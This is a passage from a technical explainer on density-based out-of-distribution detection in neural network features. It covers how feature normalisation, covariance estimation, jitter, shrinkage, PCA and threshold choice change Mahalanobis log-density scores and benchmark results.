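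The choice of loss, the quantity that training minimises, can matter just as much. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an FPR95 of 69.9% on NINCO, compared with 98.3% for a ResNet-50 trained with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls the features of one category together and pushes different categories apart. Scaling the features to length 1 lowered the FPR95 to 61.0% for the ordinary network and 59.6% for the contrastive one, so most of the contrastive network's disadvantage came from its feature lengths.

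All these figures use distances under a shared covariance. If each category had its own covariance, unequal variances would also make the categories' offsets differ. For example, 51% more variance in each of 1,024 directions lowers a category's offset by 211 nats. In real data, the differences in variance partly cancel, because a category can have more variance than another in some directions and less in others.

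### Dividing features by their length

As a remedy, Müller and Hein divide each feature vector by its own length (L2 normalisation) before fitting the means and the covariance. They normalise new inputs the same way before scoring. This needs no retraining and removes the effect of the features' overall scale, so doubling all of a network's features leaves the normalised features unchanged. But unlike a change of units, normalisation can change the ranking of inputs, because each input has its own divisor.

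Normalisation moved the features of SwinV2-B and DeiT3 closer to a Gaussian in the QQ plots. It also made the Mahalanobis score depend much less on the features' original length, and all three networks passed all 17 synthetic tests.

Discarding the length of the feature vectors lowered the average FPR95 of the 44 ImageNet models on NINCO from 53.8% to 42.9%. Across five OOD datasets, the average fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and 41 of the models improved. The exceptions were one ResNet-50 and two augreg ViTs, whose feature lengths were already well-behaved. For those two ViTs, discarding the length seems to have removed some useful information without fixing a problem.

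False alarms also spread more evenly over the categories after normalisation. With SwinV2-B and a threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, the detector wrongly flagged images from 634 of the 1,000 categories before normalisation and 728 afterwards. ImageNet has about 50 test images per category, so random false alarms would affect roughly 900 categories. Some categories therefore still have a much higher false-alarm rate than others.

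Normalising feature lengths can also improve scores from density models other than Gaussians. Cook and colleagues estimated the density with a normalising flow, a neural network that learns an invertible map from the features to a simple Gaussian and calculates the density from how much the map stretches space. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, normalising the lengths raised AUROC from 85.6% to 96.5% against SVHN and from 57.7% to 85.9% against CIFAR-100. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, AUROC rose on all four OOD datasets. For Swin-T, a small transformer, it rose on two and fell slightly on the other two, including from 79.6% to 77.0% on Places, a dataset of scenes.

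Their explanation is that feature length mostly reflects the classifier's confidence. A very clear photograph of a cat may have unusually long features, so it may receive a low density from a mixture fitted to the original features. After normalisation, but not before, images tended to receive higher densities if their original features were longer or if the network classified them correctly.

### Why normalised scores still have no common scale

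Length normalisation doesn't bring different feature spaces onto one scale. For a single fitted Gaussian, there is a lower limit on the average training score, and it grows with the number of features:

1. Every vector has length 1, so the average squared length is also 1. It equals ‖μ‖² + tr Σ, which means that tr Σ is at most 1.
2. The trace is the sum of the d eigenvalues of Σ. For a given sum, the log-determinant is largest when the eigenvalues are equal, so it can't exceed d log(1/d), or −d log d.
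3. The average of M over the training data is d.

Putting these values into the formula for the log-density gives

average training score ≥ ½ d log(d / 2πe).

Since 2πe is about 17.1, the average is positive in any space with 18 or more features. The table compares this limit with the average score of unnormalised features with variance 1 in every direction.

| Feature space | d | Average with variance 1 | Lowest average after length normalisation |
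|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, second stage | 128 | −182 | +129 |
| ResNet-18, last stage | 512 | −727 | +871 |
| Swin-T | 768 | −1,090 | +1,461 |
| SwinV2-B | 1,024 | −1,453 | +2,096 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | −2,906 | +4,902 |

Normalisation can therefore turn a large negative average into a large positive one. The limit is almost the same for a mixture with one Gaussian per category, at most log C lower.

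How far the average lies above the limit depends on how closely the features of a category point in the same direction. This is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If random pairs from a category have an average cosine similarity of s, then tr Σ for that category is 1 − s. With 512 features, the lowest possible average is +1,283 for s = 0.8 and +1,460 for s = 0.9, so a modest change in training can shift normalised scores by well over a hundred nats.

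Flexible density models can also produce log-densities that rise without limit when fitted to vectors of length 1. These vectors lie on the surface of a sphere, which has no volume in d dimensions, so they have no true density there. A flexible model can fit an ever thinner layer around this surface, and its log-densities increase as the layer thins. A Gaussian can't follow the curved surface, so its values stay finite.

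### Neural collapse

Training can also raise scores by shrinking the categories' clusters in feature space. In neural collapse, which often occurs late in the training of a classifier, the features of each category draw together around their mean, and the means move into an arrangement with equal angles between them. This lowers the log-determinant of each category's covariance, so the density of ID inputs rises. With 512 feature dimensions, halving the standard deviation in every direction raises the average score by 355 nats. The density would be infinite if the clusters shrank to single points.

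The rise depends on the clouds' absolute spread. If further training doubles the length of all the features but halves each cloud's width relative to that length, the clouds become twice as tight compared with the distances between categories. Their absolute width doesn't change, so the average ID score stays the same.

Whether neural collapse helps detection depends on how training moves the features of OOD inputs. Suppose an OOD input has M = 600, and the standard deviation of the nearest category halves in all 512 directions. If the input's features stay where they are, M rises to 2,400. The larger distance lowers the score by 900 nats and the smaller volume raises it by 355, so the score falls by 545 while the average ID score rises by 355. But if the same training pulls the OOD input toward the mean in proportion, M stays at 600 and the input's score also rises by 355, so detection does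 not improve.

Results on real networks are mixed. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023) normalised feature lengths during training as well as at test time and, as Müller and Hein report, got better results on the benchmark used for DDU. Haas and colleagues suspected that their training scheme caused neural collapse early and that this helped detection. The improvement alone can't confirm this, because normalisation also removes the problem with feature lengths.

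Cook and colleagues compared 80 ImageNet classifiers, using photographs of textures as the OOD data. Networks whose categories had more similar feature directions also detected the textures better (correlation 0.72). This similarity was almost uncorrelated with classification accuracy (−0.02), so accuracy indicates little about how well a network suits density scoring. However, the classifiers differ in many other ways, and textures look very different from most ImageNet photographs.

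*Don't Collapse Your Features* reaches the opposite conclusion in its test of CenterLoss, an extra training penalty on the distance between an input's features and its category's centre. The average AUROC over three OOD datasets was 93.66% with CenterLoss and 94.83% without it. The paper suggests that tight clusters leave less room between categories, or that they make the covariance harder to invert reliably.

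The evidence for this is weak. The comparison uses one training run of each version. Four further runs with CenterLoss gave averages between 92.09% and 94.48%, so chance alone can produce differences larger than the 1.17 points in that comparison. The run without CenterLoss beat all five runs with it, but this would still happen one time in six if CenterLoss had no effect. The final score also came from a small network that combined the Mahalanobis distance with two other measures, so it wasn't a density. That network was trained on noise images and on examples from SVHN, which was also one of the three test datasets, though the test used different images.

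### Scores that rise during training

Training length varies considerably between published methods. For CIFAR-10, Mukhoti and colleagues trained their ordinary classifiers for 350 epochs (passes through the training data), while *Don't Collapse Your Features* trained the network behind its detector for at most 40. Even with the same architecture and layer, there is no reason to expect two such networks to give equal scores.

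The amount of training data can also change the scores. Mukhoti and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on increasingly large portions of Dirty-MNIST, which mixes ordinary handwritten digits with an equal number of deliberately ambiguous ones. The feature density rose as the training set grew, while the softmax entropy stayed roughly the same. They interpreted the rise in density as a drop in the uncertainty that comes from a lack of data. That may be right, but they trained a new network on each portion, and each network had its own feature space. Tighter clusters or a smaller feature scale would also raise the density, and the raw values alone aren't enough to identify the cause.

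Scores can rise while detection gets worse. Cook and colleagues kept one classifier fixed and tracked the log-densities of a flow as they trained it on the classifier's features. Between epoch 0 and epoch 999, the scores of training, held-out ID and OOD images all increased, but AUROC fell from 96.1% to 84.4%. The flow had begun to overfit, so the gap between the scores of training and held-out ID images widened, and the held-out ID images became harder to tell from OOD images. They therefore trained their flows for a single epoch in the main experiments.

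### Feature collapse

Neural collapse is easy to confuse with feature collapse, the problem that DDU tries to prevent. Neural collapse concerns ID inputs, which gather around their category's mean. Feature collapse concerns OOD inputs, which land on the features of familiar ones. A network can have either without the other. (*Don't Collapse Your Features* adds to the confusion by using "feature collapse" for a third situation, in which one direction holds most of the variance.)

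Mukhoti and colleagues demonstrated feature collapse with three networks trained on Dirty-MNIST, using Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, as the OOD inputs. In LeNet and VGG-16, which have no residual connections, the densities of digits and clothes overlapped, even though clothes look nothing like digits. The densities separated in a ResNet-18 with residual connections and spectral normalisation.

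The three architectures differ in other ways too, so this comparison can't show which feature of the ResNet-18 caused the difference. A test on larger images gave a similar result. With ImageNet as ID data and ImageNet-O as OOD data, the density score reached an AUROC of 63.2% in a Wide-ResNet-50-2 but only 51.7% in a VGG-16, barely better than guessing.

DDU aims to limit how much the network shrinks or stretches the distances between inputs. For any two inputs, the distance between their features should be at least K_L times and at most K_U times the distance between the inputs, where K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower limit opposes feature collapse because two clearly different images can't have the same features. It also restrains neural collapse because the trace of a category's covariance is half the average squared distance between the features of two of its members, so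 a lower limit on distances keeps the total variance from shrinking to zero.

In practice, the network's design encourages this behaviour but does not fully guarantee it. Spectral normalisation limits how much the network can stretch distances. Residual connections guarantee a limit on how much it can shrink them only if the part added to each block's input stretches distances by a factor below 1. In the Dirty-MNIST experiment, the cap for each layer was 3, so this condition was not guaranteed.

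You can't detect feature collapse from ID scores alone, because they may be high and tightly grouped whether or not OOD inputs map to the same features.

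## How do sample size and covariance regularisation change the scores?

A detector estimates each category's mean and covariance from a limited number of training inputs, and the estimates fit those inputs better than they fit new ones. Training inputs therefore score higher than new ID inputs, even if the features are exactly Gaussian. If a category has fewer examples than features, its estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, and the scores then depend on the small constant added to make it invertible.

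### Why training inputs score too high

Suppose a category has n training inputs whose features follow a Gaussian exactly. Their average M is d, or d(n − 1)/n if the code divides by n − 1 when it computes the covariance. A new input from the same category has a larger average M for two reasons:

1. The fitted mean misses the true mean by a random amount. This raises the average squared deviation of a new input by a factor of 1 + 1/n.
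2. The fitted covariance is too small in some directions and too large in others, and these errors don't cancel when M divides by them. If the true variance is 1 and two estimates are 0.5 and 1.5, the estimates average 1, but their inverses average 1.33. In d dimensions, the inverse of the fitted covariance is too large by an average factor of (n − 1)/(n − d − 2).

Multiplying the two factors gives

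average M of a new ID input = (1 + 1/n) · d(n − 1)/(n − d − 2).

DDU's main experiment used a Wide-ResNet-28-10, which has 640 features, and CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per category. The formula gives an average M of 734 for new images, compared with 640 for training images. New images therefore score 47 nats lower on average, while the standard deviation of ID scores, √(d/2), is 18 nats. The fitted log-determinant is about 43 too low, so training images score 21 nats higher on average than they would under the true density. New images score 26 nats lower on average than they would under the true density, which accounts for the rest of the gap.

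A threshold that accepts 95% of training images therefore fails badly on new ones. For Gaussian features, both distributions of M have exact formulas. For training inputs, M is (n − 1)²/n times a beta variable with parameters d/2 and (n − d − 1)/2. For new inputs, it is (1 + 1/n) · d(n − 1)/(n − d) times an F variable with d and n − d degrees of freedom. With the CIFAR-10 numbers, 95% of training images have an M below 696. New images have an average of 734 and a standard deviation of 44, so 81% of them lie above 696. The detector would flag 81% of new ID images instead of 5%. (This assumes that the categories have similar log-determinants. Large differences between categories would spread out the scores and soften the effect.)

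In the appendix to their paper, Mukhoti and colleagues suggest setting the threshold from the training set, using a 99% quantile. On Gaussian features with the same n and d, a threshold that accepts 99% of training images would flag about 62% of new ones. Each category would need about 12,000 images to reduce the gap between training and new scores to one standard deviation, and that number grows roughly as d to the power 1.5.

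Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, demonstrated the gap on simulated Gaussian data with M = 2,000 features. If the covariance were known perfectly, the typical distance from the true mean would be √M, or about 45. New ID points lay at distances of up to about 62 with 5,000 training points and up to about 50 with 20,000. They conclude that OOD inputs closer than this upper limit look the same as ID inputs.

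That conclusion is too strong for ranking, because estimation error increases the distances of new ID and OOD inputs together. In one of their tests, the OOD points came from the same Gaussian, shifted by a distance of 8. The test statistic comparing ID and OOD distances rose from 39 with 5,000 training points to 154 with 50,000, but they also used ten times as many test points, which raises the statistic too. For the same setting, the Gaussian formulas give an AUROC of about 71% with 5,000 training points, 75% with 50,000 and 76% with a known covariance. Estimation error therefore lowers AUROC by a few points there, but makes a threshold taken from the training scores useless. But ranking fails when the number of training points falls to about the number of features. In another of their simulations, with 2,000 points and 2,000 features, AUROC was about 50%.

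On real networks, the covariance is only one cause of the gap between training and test scores. Maciejewski and colleagues measured this gap for CIFAR-10 images in a ResNet-101 with 2,048 features, as the difference in mean distance divided by its standard error. Averaged over categories, the gap was 40.1 with separate covariances, 8.8 with a shared one, and 8.9 with plain Euclidean distance, which uses no covariance. Estimating 2,048 feature means from 5,000 images can't produce a gap of 8.9, so the likely cause is that the network has learned to place its training images close to their category means. Refitting the density on other data would not undo this, but scores from held-out images include both this effect and that of the covariance.

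### Fewer examples than features

CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per category. Relative to their mean, the features of these images span at most 499 directions, so a category's covariance matrix in 640 dimensions has at least 141 directions with no variance. The matrix is therefore singular, meaning its determinant is zero and it has no inverse. The usual fix is to add a small constant ε, called the jitter, to every diagonal entry, which raises the variance in those directions from zero to ε.

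The 141 directions contribute −½ · 141 · log ε to the score through the log-determinant, so each tenfold reduction in jitter adds 162 nats to every score. They also contribute −q/(2ε) through M, where q is the input's squared deviation in those directions. For training images of that category, q is zero, but new images almost always deviate a little, and dividing by a tiny ε turns that small deviation into a very large distance.

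The table shows the combined contribution of the 141 directions, without the constant d log 2π term, assuming that a new ID image has an average squared deviation of 0.001 in each direction.

| Jitter ε | Training image | New ID image |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | +1,623 | about −700 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | +974 | −69,526 |
| 10⁻⁴ | +649 | −56 |
| 10⁻³ | +487 | +416 |
| 10⁻² | +325 | +318 |
| 10⁻¹ | +162 | +162 |

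New images score highest when the jitter equals their true average squared deviation, here 0.001. The jitter is in effect a guess at the variance in directions that the category's training images give no information about. If the jitter is far too small, training scores and new ID scores don't overlap, and a threshold taken from the training set flags every new image.

Despite this, the score can still rank new images usefully, because with a very small jitter it mostly measures how far an image lies outside the span of the nearest category's training images. Mukhoti and colleagues applied DDU to CIFAR-100 with the same 640-feature architecture and reached an AUROC of 83.1% against Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, compared with 81.5% for softmax entropy.

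### How software chooses the jitter

Fortuna, a library for uncertainty estimation, adapted its DDU code from Mukhoti and colleagues' code. It tries up to twelve jitters in order: 0, the smallest normal double-precision number (about 10⁻³⁰⁸), and then the powers of ten from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹. For each jitter, it computes the log-density of every category mean under every category's Gaussian. For all categories, it uses the first jitter that produces no NaN ("not a number", which signals a failed calculation).

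The test checks only whether the arithmetic works, not whether the density fits new data. Rounding can turn a zero variance into a tiny positive number, so a singular matrix may pass with no jitter. The variances in its empty directions are then only rounding error. The jitter needed to pass can also depend on the hardware and the number format. In single precision, for example, adding 10⁻¹⁰ to a variance of 1 changes nothing. If one category's covariance matrix fails the test, the jitter rises for all categories. Two training runs of the same network can therefore get different jitters, and in the CIFAR-100 example each step of the ladder moves even the training scores by 162 nats.

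If all twelve jitters fail, the code keeps the last one and later replaces each NaN log-density with 0. In a feature space where in-distribution inputs score around −700, a category that failed this way would make every input look extremely familiar.

The mixture detector in *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gmm* adds a fixed 10⁻⁶ by default. This makes runs more consistent, but the jitter's size relative to the variances differs between feature spaces. It is negligible where the variances are near 1 and matters much more where features have length 1, because the average variance over 640 such features is at most 0.0016. A fixed jitter also breaks the rule that multiplying all features by a constant shifts every score equally. Multiplying by 10 increases q a hundredfold while ε stays the same, so a new image's M in the empty directions rises from 141,000 to 14.1 million.

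Fortuna and pytorch-ood return different quantities. Fortuna returns the negative log-density, without category weights. The pytorch-ood documentation describes the score as the negative log-likelihood of the mixture, but the code returns the smallest M divided by d. On the CIFAR-10 example, this would average 1.00 for training images and 1.15 for new ones. According to a comment in the code, large scores caused numerical problems in later steps, and leaving out the log-determinants preserves the ranking. The claim about ranking holds when all categories share a covariance, but this detector gives each category its own.

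detectors, another library, pools the covariance over categories and also adds 10⁻⁶. Its scoring code, however, passes a triangular factor of the inverse covariance to a function that expects the full inverse. For uncorrelated features, this divides each squared deviation by the standard deviation instead of the variance.

### Densities that rise with the amount of data

Singular covariances probably explain the most extreme numbers in the Dirty-MNIST experiment described in the previous section, in which feature density rose as the training set grew. Mukhoti and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 as well. The network was a ResNet-18, which has 512 features, so the size of each training set gives the number of directions without variance:

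| Training set | Images per category | Directions without variance | Average test log-density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of Dirty-MNIST | about 120 | 393 | −2.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 2% of Dirty-MNIST | about 240 | 273 | −7.9 × 10¹³ |
| 10% of Dirty-MNIST | about 1,200 | 0 | −1,279 |
| 10% of CIFAR-10 | about 500 | 13 | −1,715 |
| 20% of CIFAR-10 | about 1,000 | 0 | −1,290 |
| 100% of CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 0 | −325 |

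On Dirty-MNIST, the average rises from −7.9 × 10¹³ to −1,279 once each category has more images than there are features. A score of −2.7 × 10¹⁴ requires an M of about 5 × 10¹⁴. If the squared deviation is 1, the fitted variance must be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, which looks like rounding error or a tiny jitter. The smallest CIFAR-10 subset should also have singular covariances, but its average is only −1,715. A larger jitter in that fit would explain the difference, but the averages alone can't confirm it.

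Mukhoti and colleagues interpret the rise in density as falling uncertainty. As evidence, they report that the negative log-density correlates with disagreement within an ensemble of five networks, at 0.81 on Dirty-MNIST and 0.96 on CIFAR-10. Each correlation is computed from three training sets, so it shows little more than that both quantities fall as the amount of training data grows.

Each subset had its own retrained network, and the Gaussian formulas give a rough estimate of how much this matters. The average score rose by 965 nats from 20% to 100% of CIFAR-10. If the feature space were fixed and the features were Gaussian, better estimates of the means and covariances would account for about 174 nats of that rise. The rest must come from changes in the feature space or from features that aren't Gaussian.

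*Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) separates the two effects by keeping the network fixed. The network was trained on only five examples per category to classify users' requests by purpose. The experiment extracted features for the full training set of about 30,000 requests and varied how many it used to estimate the covariance. Detection was poor with 60 requests, so too small a sample can harm a detector even if the feature space stays the same.

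### Simpler covariances

The remedies all reduce how much the detector has to estimate. A full covariance for 640 features has 205,120 separate entries. The next table gives the average M of new ID images and, after the comma, the share of them that the detector flags if its threshold accepts 95% of training images. The calculation uses Gaussian features and, for the shared covariance, the same true covariance in every category.

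| Covariance | CIFAR-10 (5,000 per category) | CIFAR-100 (500 per category) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, 640 features | 734, 81% | no inverse |
| Shared, 640 features | 648, 8% | 650, 9% |
| Separate and diagonal, 640 features | 640, 5% | 644, 7% |
| Separate, 64 principal components | 64.9, 6% | 73.7, 26% |

Sharing one covariance across categories multiplies the number of examples used to estimate it by the number of categories. Ahuja and colleagues note that the matrix is then invertible as long as the whole training set has more inputs than features. Sharing also discards the differences between the categories' covariances. Some of those differences are only sampling noise, which gives a category's estimated variance in a given direction a typical relative error of √(2/n) for n examples. ImageNet has roughly 1,300 training images per category, so noise would produce differences of about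 4%. Müller and Hein measured typical differences of 22% and 51%, so sharing discards real structure there. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) offers a fuller check, which draws sample covariances from one shared matrix and compares the distances between them with the distances between the real ones.

Uneven category sizes strengthen the case for sharing one covariance across categories. *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?* (2026) studied a version of CIFAR-100 in which some categories have very few images. The median effective rank, roughly the number of directions that carry the variance, was 3.3 for separate covariances and 115.5 for a shared covariance of features scaled to length 1. The comparison changes both the scaling and the sharing, so these figures don't show how much each contributed.

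A diagonal covariance keeps one variance per feature and ignores correlations. The false-alarm rate stays close to the target, but the model fits correlated features badly. If two features have a correlation of 0.9, ignoring it lowers their average joint log-density by 0.83 nats. With 320 such pairs, the average ID score would fall by 266 nats.

None of these choices detects OOD inputs best everywhere. Maciejewski and colleagues compared them on the ResNet-101 and on a DenseNet-169 with 1,664 features. The figures are AUROC:

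| Training data → OOD data | Euclidean | Diagonal | Shared | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 93.0% | 86.6% | 91.1% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 78.2% | 85.9% |
| CIFAR-100 → SVHN | 75.2% | 85.9% | 81.8% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 73.3% | 69.8% | 65.7% | 69.4% |

Neither shared nor separate full covariances performed best on any of these four pairs. The separate covariances for CIFAR-100, each estimated from 500 images in 1,664 dimensions, did about as well as the shared one or better. A lower false-alarm rate in the earlier table therefore doesn't imply better detection.

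### Shrinkage

Shrinkage keeps the full matrix but pulls it toward a round cloud with the same total variance. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) uses it because the ordinary estimate becomes unstable once d is a noticeable fraction of n. If S is the fitted covariance and I the identity matrix, the new covariance is

(1 − ρ) S + ρ (tr S / d) I,

where ρ is between 0 and 1. Every eigenvalue moves toward the average variance, tr S / d. Unlike a fixed jitter, the amount added grows with the scale of the features, so multiplying all features by a constant again shifts every score equally.

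Even mild shrinkage can change the scores substantially. The cloud from the section on numerical size has a variance of 1.99 in half of its 512 directions and 0.01 in the other half. With ρ = 0.1, these variances become 1.891 and 0.109. The larger log-determinant lowers every score by 299 nats, but the average ID distance also falls from 512 to 293, which raises the average ID score by 110 nats. The net effect is that the average ID score drops by 190 nats.

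The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses ρ from the data to minimise the expected squared error over the entries of the covariance matrix. The widest directions dominate this error, while a density score depends heavily on the narrowest ones. Suppose one direction holds 55% of the variance, about as much as in the network in the previous section, and the other 639 share the rest equally. With 500 images, the best ρ by this criterion is only 0.9%. Each of the 141 empty directions then gets about one-fiftieth of its true variance, so together they add about 7,400 to the M of a new ID image, instead of 141. The matrix is invertible, but a threshold set from the training scores would still flag practically every new image.

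Shrinkage also limits how much weight low-variance directions can have. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) points out that adding λ to every variance caps that weight at 1/λ, and argues that the Mahalanobis score then can't use directions in which both ID and OOD features barely vary. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports that the score is also limited when the useful differences lie in high-variance directions. M divides deviations in those directions by a large number, which a small ρ hardly changes.

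Software often combines several of these adjustments. *CLASP* (2026) standardises each feature, applies Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage and then adds a constant. *MM++* (2026) shrinks even a shared covariance, because it can still be close to singular. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026), a method for finding industrial defects, uses a fixed ρ and describes two further safeguards, a minimum eigenvalue and a jitter that increases until the calculation succeeds. The name of a shrinkage method may not reveal the setting used. For example, *Act, Think or Abstain* describes its shrinkage as Ledoit–Wolf but fixes ρ at 0.01. Reproducing a score requires the final values of all these constants.

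### Fewer directions

Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the features onto the directions in which they vary most. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (2020) keeps enough directions to retain 99.5% of the variance, so that it can fit a separate covariance for each category. Ahuja and colleagues also found that PCA improved detection by making it possible to fit more general densities. However, the table of false-alarm rates shows that 500 examples are not many even for 64 principal components.

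PCA discards the lowest-variance directions, so an OOD input that deviates only in those directions scores like an in-distribution input. PCA also changes the scale of the scores, because the dimension d falls and the log-determinant loses its smallest eigenvalues. Scores from 64 and 640 components are therefore no more comparable than scores from two different networks.

Variance is also a poor guide to which directions help detection. In tests on images of industrial products, *Gaussian Image Anomaly Detection with Greedy Eigencomponent Selection* (2023) added components one at a time according to how much they improved AUROC. With 30 to 40 components, this method consistently beat selection by variance. For several products, fewer than ten components separated normal from defective items almost perfectly. But calculating AUROC requires examples of defects, which a detector for unknown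 inputs usually lacks.

### Mixtures without categories

Without category labels, someone also has to choose the number of Gaussians in the mixture, its components. Adding components almost always raises the density of the training inputs, so the training fit alone can't settle the question. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty for complexity:

BIC = k log n − 2 log L,

where k is the number of adjustable parameters, n the number of training inputs and L the density that the mixture assigns to the whole training set. The best mixture is the one with the lowest BIC.

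In high dimensions, BIC's penalty on parameters dominates. With 640 features, each extra component adds 205,761 parameters (640 for its mean, 205,120 for its covariance and one for its weight). With 50,000 training inputs, BIC favours an extra component only if it raises the average training log-density by more than about 22 nats. With 64 features, the required increase is only about 0.23 nats. BIC can therefore choose one component in the full space and many after PCA, for the same data.

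The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) recommends applying PCA first and then using BIC as a guide to the number of components. *Uncertainty-Aware PCA for Arbitrarily Distributed Data Modeled by Gaussian Mixture Models* (2025) also chooses the number after PCA, because BIC was unstable in the original space, but then fits that many components to all the original features. Fitting in the original space brings back the shortage of data. If 50,000 inputs are split equally, ten components get 5,000 each, as in the CIFAR-10 example, but a hundred get only 500 each, which makes every covariance in 640 dimensions singular.

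*Act, Think or Abstain* chose three mixture components based on how well its detector separated a robot's successful attempts from its failures. This method tests the detector on its intended task, but it requires recorded failures.

Choosing a sensible number of components can't make up for uninformative features. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested detectors on networks that predict properties of materials and have no categories. One detector used BIC to choose the number of components, from 1 to 128, and then scored inputs by Mahalanobis distance. Its average AUROC over 264 test settings was 51.3%, and the best of the 15 detectors reached only 53.1%. Even a linear classifier trained on labelled OOD examples averaged 54.3%, so in most settings the features contained little information that any density could use to detect OOD inputs.

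## What happens when a threshold is reused on another problem?

A log-density threshold is meaningful only for the network, layer and fitted density that produced the scores. If any of these changes, the same threshold may flag every input or almost none. The three example spaces from the section on numerical size show both failures. Each row of the table shows what happens in all three spaces when the threshold is set to flag 5% of ID inputs in one of them.

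| Threshold | In space A | In space B | In space C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −753.4, from A | flags 5% of ID inputs | accepts anything up to 2.4 times the typical ID distance | flags everything |
| +425.6, from B | flags everything | flags 5% of ID inputs | flags everything |
| −2,959.2, from C | accepts anything up to 3.1 times the typical ID distance | accepts anything up to 3.8 times the typical ID distance | flags 5% of ID inputs |

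In space C, the highest possible score is −1,882, at the mean, so no input can reach A's threshold. In space B, the highest score is +708, and the detector flags an input only if its score falls 1,462 nats below that, which takes an M of about 2,924. The detector therefore accepts an OOD input with an M of 1,000, even though that is 15 standard deviations above the ID average of 512.

The failure in C is obvious because every input raises an alarm. The failure in B is harder to notice because a detector that never raises an alarm looks the same as a good detector that has received only familiar inputs.

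### Unequal false alarms within one problem

A single mixture can have the same problem, as the earlier example with two equally common categories showed. The effect is worse when a category is both rare and widely spread. Suppose one category makes up 90% of the ID data and has a standard deviation of 1 in each of 512 directions, while the other makes up 10% and has a standard deviation of 1.1. If the categories are well separated, their average scores are −726.6 and −777.6, and the scores within each category have a standard deviation of 16.

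The threshold that flags 5% of all ID inputs is then about −778, in the middle of the rare category's scores. It flags 49% of the rare category and 0.1% of the common one, so the detector is useless for the rare category even though the overall false-alarm rate is the intended 5%.

Sharing one covariance doesn't solve this. The log-determinants no longer differ, but the shared variance of 1.021 is too small for the rare category and slightly too large for the common one. The average M becomes 607 for the rare category and 501 for the common one, and a threshold that flags 5% overall again flags 49% of the rare category.

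Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, found a similar imbalance in microscope images of mouse liver. Their ID categories were healthy tissue and several known kinds of damage. The detector measured the Mahalanobis distance to the predicted category under a shared covariance, on features scaled to length 1. One threshold for all categories, set to accept 98.6% of the training and validation scores, flagged only 0.07% of healthy test pixels as OOD but 28.08% of pixels with known damage. (Separate thresholds per category lowered the second figure to 3.64%, at the cost of more missed OOD pixels.)

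A single threshold can also produce very different false-alarm rates across categories when the score isn't a density. In *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) tested seven trained classifiers with thresholds set to accept 95% of in-distribution images. When the score was the network's largest output before the softmax, false-alarm rates ranged from 2.5% to 8.8% across the categories of CIFAR-10, and from 0% to 27.1% across those of ImageNet. A score based on nearest neighbours flagged 67.5% of the images in one category of German traffic signs.

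### Why benchmarks hide the problem

Space B is a rescaled copy of space A, and neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on the size of the scores. A results table can therefore list identical figures for the two detectors, even though neither can use the other's threshold.

Many benchmarks never choose a threshold. Yu and colleagues evaluated their detectors for materials with more than 13,000 AUROC measurements. This suited their purpose, which was to find out whether the features contained any usable information, but AUROC alone is not enough for choosing a detector to deploy. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, compared detectors on nine kinds of anomaly. For one kind, a detector with a better AUROC than another also had a higher false-alarm rate when both caught 95% of anomalies.

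*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* criticizes benchmarks for treating each pair of ID and OOD datasets as a separate classification task, which lets the threshold change from one OOD dataset to the next. Someone who deploys a detector doesn't know what OOD inputs will arrive and has to choose one threshold for all of them.

Whether this criticism applies depends on how a benchmark sets its threshold. *MahaVar* (2026) describes the usual rule, which accepts 95% of ID validation inputs. This threshold depends only on ID scores, so adding OOD datasets doesn't change it. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar et al., 2021) and *OOD-RL-Bench* instead set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, and then report the share of ID inputs that it flags, so their threshold changes with each OOD dataset.

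In the ten-input example from the first section, catching every OOD input meant flagging three of the five ID inputs. If the OOD inputs had instead scored between −300 and −500, a threshold of −299 would have caught them all, and the false-alarm rate would have fallen from 60% to zero. Both rates are correct for their own OOD data, but a deployed detector can't use both thresholds.

The criticism holds only for the second rule, at least for a single network. Neither rule gives a threshold that would work on another network.

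### The area under the threshold curve

*Beyond AUROC & co.* also proposes a measure, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which is meant to favour detectors that leave a wide gap between ID and OOD scores. Two detectors can both have an AUROC of 100% even if one has a wide range of good thresholds and the other has almost none.

AUTC requires scores between 0 and 1, with higher values for less familiar inputs. It is the average of the areas under two curves, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, each plotted against the threshold. AUTC is 0 if all ID inputs score 0 and all OOD inputs score 1, and 0.5 if the detector can't tell them apart.

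These areas have a simple meaning. An ID input with score s is a false alarm at every threshold below s, so it contributes s to the first area. An OOD input with score s is a miss at every threshold above s, so it contributes 1 − s to the second. Hence

AUTC = ½ [1 − (average OOD score − average ID score)].

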